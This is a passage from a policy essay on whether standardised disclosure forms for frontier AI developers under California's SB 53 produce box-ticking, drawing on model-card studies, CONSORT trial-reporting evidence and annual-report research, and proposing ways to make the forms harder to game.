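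Developers don't always do the minimum. California would arguably accept a summary of a few pages, yet OpenAI and Anthropic publish very long system cards. The assumption that companies do as little as possible to comply fits reluctant developers better than keen ones, but a law has to work for the reluctant ones.

The evidence that readers reward completion is mixed. Liang and colleagues added their 42 cards in two batches and tracked downloads for the three weeks before and after, using 92 similar models as a comparison group. In the batch of 16, weekly downloads rose by 29%, while the comparison group showed no significant change. In the batch of 26, downloads rose by about 2% in both groups. The researchers suspect that the Thanksgiving holiday hid an effect in the larger batch. Even if the cards did cause the 29% rise, people choosing a free model to download don't want the same things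 as a regulator, and the study can't show whether downloaders were rewarding complete cards or helpful ones.

The last step has the least evidence. Nobody seems to have measured how much time safety staff at frontier developers spend on disclosures, or what they would otherwise do with that time. The worry is plausible, because developers often test models and write reports under intense time pressure, as McCaslin and colleagues note. But McCaslin and colleagues also expect a common standard to save time, since staff would no longer have to work out what to report. A form can also improve the work, because a team that must state how many times it ran each test has a reason to start keeping count.

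### Procedures for display

The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan explained the gap between paperwork and practice differently in their 1977 article *Institutionalized Organizations*. They argued that organisations adopt many offices, policies and procedures because outsiders expect them. A company without the expected procedures looks irresponsible and may lose support, whether or not they help anyone do the job.

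Following the procedures closely can get in the way of the work, and different outsiders may expect incompatible things. Organisations often respond by separating their procedures from their actual work, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. They keep the procedures visible, let staff work as seems practical, and avoid inspections that would expose the difference. They also describe their goals in terms that are easy to satisfy. In one of Meyer and Rowan's examples, hospitals define their goal as treating patients rather than curing them.

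A developer's published framework can become decoupled from its safety work, and so be a bad guide to what its safety team does, even if the developer moves no effort from safety to paperwork. The team might do excellent work that has little to do with the framework, or it might do poor work while the framework looks impressive.

Decoupling is hard to prove from outside. Zhu thinks developers' vagueness about weakened commitments is consistent with it, but also considers an innocent explanation. In a study of the Challenger space shuttle disaster, the sociologist Diane Vaughan described how specialisation can keep every part of an organisation from seeing how far the whole has departed from its rules. A developer's framework and practice could drift apart in the same way, without anyone intending the framework to be just for show.

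If a company is decoupling, another form gives it one more thing to display. But if its teams don't know what the others are doing, whoever fills in the form has to collect the facts from all of them, and may discover the problem while doing so.

### Mostly empty model cards

Early model cards show how developers use a standard format when nobody enforces it. Liang and colleagues examined all 74,970 models on Hugging Face in October 2022 and found that 32,111, or 43%, had a card. Those models accounted for 90.5% of all downloads. The researchers then used software to search each card for the sections that Hugging Face recommends.

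| Section | All 32,111 cards | 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Most developers left the awkward sections out instead of filling them with empty phrases. The share of cards with limitations and evaluation sections also fell over time.

Some sections did follow the requested form but contained little information. Only 26.9% of the evaluation sections (roughly 4% of all cards) contained sentences about results, though the software that sorted the sentences may have missed results in tables. Among the 100 most downloaded models, about nine in ten limitations sections included a disclaimer, such as a warning that the model was "not intended for production", which would be true of a great many models. Just over half of these sections also described a limitation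 of the model itself, so the disclaimers didn't always replace real information.

The environmental sections are probably not box-ticking, though they look like the clearest case of it. Of the 639 sections, 542 matched the template text of two automated model-building tools. The developers may not have thought about the subject, but the tools track carbon emissions, which is why Liang and colleagues welcome them. A measured figure, even one that software inserts automatically, is more useful to a reader than a thoughtful paragraph without one.

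Most of these developers were small teams or hobbyists, and no law required them to write anything. Developers in a newer sample also favored easy technical items. Mamirov and colleagues found that more than 90 of 100 cards covered the model's design, computing needs and test measures, but only about 20 discussed how to interpret the model's inner workings.

### The first filings under California's laws

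California's training-data law, AB 2013, took effect on the same day as SB 53 and is early evidence of what large developers do when the law requires only a summary. It requires companies that offer generative AI to the public to post a "high-level summary" of the data they trained it on. The law doesn't define "high-level" and has no compliance mechanism, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's client alert *California’s AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* (2025).

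PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic responded to California's training data disclosure law with broad descriptions that kept close to its wording and revealed little about particular datasets. In Model Republic's *Why is Anthropic’s training data disclosure AI-generated?*, a critic wrote that Anthropic's disclosure seemed "written to be maximally vague". The critic had hoped the law would make companies look more closely at their own data, and doubted that writing this document had taught Anthropic anything.

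These disclosures are generic, but they may not be box-ticking. Lawmakers required a high-level summary and received one, so the disclosures may be honest minimal compliance with a weak requirement. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, call this kind of problem a specification gap, meaning that the disclosures a law requires can't achieve the law's purpose. Under AB 2013, for example, a developer has to say whether its data include copyrighted material. A novelist who wants to know whether a company used her book learns almost nothing from a "yes". She would need a way to submit the book and find out whether it was in the data.

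Shen and colleagues add that outsiders can rarely verify even the basic descriptions by studying the finished model. A model may have learned from a book without repeating any passage from it, and its answers don't show whether the people whose data it learned from consented. So a more precise question would help the novelist only if someone could also check the answer.

Much less evidence exists about wording under SB 53, and nobody seems to have compared all the published frameworks with the text of the law. Zhu found one clause in Anthropic's compliance framework, about publishing and justifying revisions within 30 days, that follows the statute almost word for word. Copying the law is harmless there, because a 30-day deadline is specific enough for anyone to check. Copying would be much worse in a section on thresholds, because the statute gives no numbers for them.

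Anthropic praises SB 53 for "preserving flexibility in how developers implement their safety measures". That flexibility also lets developers give generic answers. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* lists the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California faces in implementing the law, so the state could still press for more specific frameworks.

### A checklist for clinical trials

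Medicine has the best evidence that a standard list can improve reporting. In a randomised trial, researchers assign patients to treatments at random. Readers of a published trial need to know how they did this, because doctors who can predict the next assignment may steer healthier patients towards the treatment they prefer. Researchers often left such details out. In 1996, a group of trial specialists and journal editors published CONSORT, a checklist of what every trial report should include, and more than 600 journals had endorsed it by 2012.

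*Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting* (Turner, Shamseer and colleagues, 2012) combined 50 evaluations covering 16,604 trials. Its main comparison was between journals that endorsed the CONSORT checklist and journals that didn't. Reporting was more complete in the endorsing journals on 25 of 27 measures, and the difference was statistically significant on five of those. One of the five was an overall score. The table shows the other four, plus the two measures on which endorsing journals did not do better. A ratio of 1.81 means that the share of trials reporting the item adequately was 81% higher in endorsing journals.

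| Item in the trial report | Evaluations | Ratio (99% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| How researchers concealed upcoming assignments | 16 | 1.81 (1.25–2.61) |
| How they decided the number of patients | 11 | 1.61 (1.13–2.29) |
| How they generated the random order | 14 | 1.59 (1.38–1.84) |
| Scientific background | 5 | 1.07 (1.01–1.14) |
| Details of the treatments | 6 | 1.00 (0.95–1.05) |
| Who could take part | 6 | 0.95 (0.56–1.62) |

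The largest gains were on narrow technical questions. Narrow questions may work better, or researchers may already have been describing their treatments well, which would leave little room for improvement. Either way, the result is evidence against the most pessimistic view of forms, that they produce only box-ticking. The evaluators read the published articles, not the completed checklists, so authors who only ticked the boxes would not have raised these figures.

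There are good reasons for caution about the review's findings. None of the 50 evaluations was a randomised experiment, and journals that endorse checklists may attract more careful authors anyway. Three of the review's five researchers led the development of CONSORT. The review also measured how completely authors described their trials, which doesn't show whether the trials were well run.

A later experiment, *Impact of a web-based tool (WebCONSORT) to improve the reporting*, did randomise authors. It recruited journals that endorsed CONSORT but didn't require authors to submit a completed checklist. Some authors got a tool that built a checklist suited to their trial, and they had to submit the checklist with their revised article. The others got only a tool for drawing a diagram of how patients moved through the trial. Articles in both groups reported about half of the relevant items,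 with no clear difference between the groups.

Progress has also been slow. *Assessment of reporting quality of randomized controlled trials* surveyed trials of one type of dietary fibre. It found that authors reported 15 of 36 items significantly more often from 2010, when a revised checklist came out, and the rest about as often as before. The estimates are very imprecise, and reporting may have been improving for other reasons. The *CONSORT 2025 statement* still describes trial reporting as inadequate, almost thirty years after the first checklist.

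### Longer and vaguer annual reports

Company reporting gives more support to the pessimists. *The Evolution of 10-K Textual Disclosure* (Travis Dyer, Mark Lang and Lorien Stice-Lawrence, 2017) studied the annual reports that US companies filed between 1996 and 2013. Over that period, the reports became longer, more repetitive, less specific and harder to read. Companies used more boilerplate and copied more from the previous year's report, and hard information made up a smaller share of the text.

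The researchers used software to sort the text into 150 topics and found that three of them, fair-value accounting, internal controls and risk factors, accounted for virtually all the growth in length. New requirements from accounting standard-setters and the securities regulator explained most of the increase, but much of the added disclosure was generic.

Investors weren't necessarily worse off. If a report doubles in length and the proportion of hard information falls by a quarter, the report still contains 50% more hard information than before, although it is harder to find. The study also doesn't show that the companies managed their risks worse. Many probably wrote broad warnings to protect themselves in court, and they might have done so under any disclosure rule.

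Differences in the questions may explain much of the contrast with medicine. A trial report has to state how its researchers assigned patients to treatments, which a stock sentence can't do. A company describing its business risks can write something true that would also apply to most of its competitors. SB 53 is closer to the business case, since developers describe their general approach to each of its ten topics. STREAM, the standard for reporting biological and chemical tests, is closer to CONSORT, which McCaslin and colleagues cite as a standard that helped an established field.

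### When developers choose what to show

Without a standard, developers can leave out whatever looks bad. Kawakami and colleagues' interviewees worried that companies document only their most presentable models. McCaslin and colleagues describe companies that tried many variants of a model to score well on an ordinary benchmark, or compared their model with out-of-date scores for its rivals. They fear similar habits could spread to safety tests. Their examples from other industries include the drug company Merck, which obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years.

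Selective disclosure is often worse for readers than an empty answer because they may not know that anything is missing. Suppose ten of 20 developers run a dangerous-capability test and three get alarming results. If publication is voluntary, the seven with good results publish them and the other 13 stay silent. A regulator can't tell the three models with alarming results from the ten that nobody tested. If every developer has to give a score or write "not tested", the three must publish the bad result, lie, or give an evasive answer, from which the regulator can at least learn which developers to contact.

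This reasoning works well for test results but much less well for policies. Any developer asked to describe its safety culture can write an agreeable paragraph, and the regulator learns nothing from receiving 20 of them. Requiring an answer would make disclosures longer without making bad news harder to hide.

Companies can also cheat on a standard test. McCaslin and colleagues mention Volkswagen, which manipulated the emissions testing of its diesel cars. The test was mandatory, but Volkswagen used software that detected test conditions and reduced emissions only then, so the official results were complete and comparable but badly misleading. A standard form makes omissions harder, but regulators still need a way to check whether the answers are true.

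For test results, having no standard seems riskier than box-ticking. For descriptions of policy and procedure, the two risks are closer in size, and a regulator might do better to require fewer of these descriptions.

### Making forms harder to game

Regulators can start by asking questions that have no generic answer. They can test a question by replacing the developer's name in the reply with a rival's. If the reply would still be true, the question is too vague.

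| Question that permits a generic answer | Question that requires a fact |
|---|---|
| How do you approach outside assessment? | Who tested this model, on which dates, and what was their most serious finding? |
| How do you make sure that elicitation is adequate? | Which method raised the score most, and by how much? |
| How do you respond to incidents? | When did you last stop a test for safety reasons, and how long after the first alert? |

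Asking for specific facts is the remedy with the most evidence behind it, because reporting improved on CONSORT's narrow items, though that evidence is indirect. Some important matters, such as how a developer weighed two conflicting tests, can't be stated as a single fact, so the form still needs room for prose.

Under a "comply or explain" rule, which Britain uses for its corporate governance code, a company may depart from a requirement if it gives its reasons. This suits a young science, where a standard item will sometimes make no sense for a particular model. STREAM already works this way for developers that have no human baseline. But explaining can also become box-ticking. A regulator could require developers to state what they did instead, and reject an explanation reused for a second model unless the developer shows that it still applies. Nobody seems to have tested such a rule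 on frontier developers.

Spot checks deal with false answers, which better questions can't prevent. The developer in the earlier example could save $200,000 by inventing a test result. If officials pick two of its 40 answers at random and demand the test logs, they have a 5% chance of picking the invented one. With a maximum fine of $1 million, the expected fine is therefore at most $50,000. Officials would have to check eight answers for the expected fine to equal the saving. Under New York's $3 million maximum for repeat violations, three checks would be enough. These calculations assume that officials can always detect the lie from the logs and that the state always wins the full fine, so more checks would be needed in practice.

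Turner and colleagues couldn't assess how much checking matters because so few journals said whether their editors checked articles against the checklist, but they think journals need to do more than endorse it. California doesn't yet require outside checks of AI developers. Its two new laws on AI auditors don't make a developer hire one (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*).

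A regulator could also rotate some questions. Developers would answer a fixed core every time, plus a few new questions they saw only after finishing their tests. They couldn't prepare stock answers to the new questions or plan their testing around them. The rotating questions should cover facts that a competent team would have recorded anyway, such as how many test runs crashed, or honest developers will have nothing to report. The core has to stay the same because answers to the rotating questions wouldn't be comparable from year to year. This remedy is also untested for safety disclosures.

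Finally, each item could lapse on a set date unless the regulator gave a reason to renew it. This would remove items that developers had learned to answer by rote or whose underlying test had stopped being informative. CONSORT's editors revised their checklist in 2001, 2010 and 2025, which is far too slow for AI. But frequent revision makes it harder to learn whether a form works. When Turner and colleagues searched the literature in May 2010, they excluded that year's new checklist because it was too recent to have been properly evaluated. If a regulator replaced a quarter of its items each year, half of the original items would remain after two years. Researchers could use those to see whether the answers had become more informative or only more polished.
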